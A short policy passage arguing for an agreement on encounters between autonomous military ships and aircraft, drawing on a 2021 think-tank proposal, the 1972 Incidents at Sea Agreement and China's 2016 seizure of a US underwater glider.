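Unmanned ships and aircraft, like cyber tools, could malfunction near a rival's forces. In a 2021 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, and Paul Scharre proposed an agreement on incidents between autonomous systems. They modeled it on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. States would settle in advance how their unmanned ships and aircraft behave near each other and near crewed vessels. Horowitz and Scharre also suggested marking autonomous systems and declaring some areas off-limits to them.

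The need for such rules is older than the current AI boom. In December 2016, a Chinese navy ship picked up an American underwater glider off the Philippines while the survey ship operating it was nearby. The American crew radioed to ask for it back, but the Chinese ship sailed off with it. China returned it five days later. Nobody was aboard the glider, which probably made it easier for the Chinese to take and for the Americans to stay calm. But if it had been an armed boat with orders to defend itself, its software might have treated the approach as an attack.

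The 1972 rules worked partly because captains could recognise signals and use judgement. Software follows its programming, and neither navy would reveal the conditions under which its drones fire, since an enemy who knew them could stay just below the threshold or deliberately provoke a shot. A government could also send a drone to ram a rival's vessel and falsely call it a malfunction, losing only the drone.

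An agreement could get around the secrecy by regulating only what the other side can see. It might set a minimum distance, a light or radio signal that means "no one aboard", and a standard manoeuvre for breaking off. To discourage false claims of malfunction, it could make the owner responsible for damage whatever the cause, and require it to withdraw all drones of the same type from the area until it had explained the fault. These penalties would apply to real accidents as well as false claims. Neither government would have to show its code. Naval officers from both countries already meet twice a year to review encounters at sea, and they could start by agreeing on the minimum distance.
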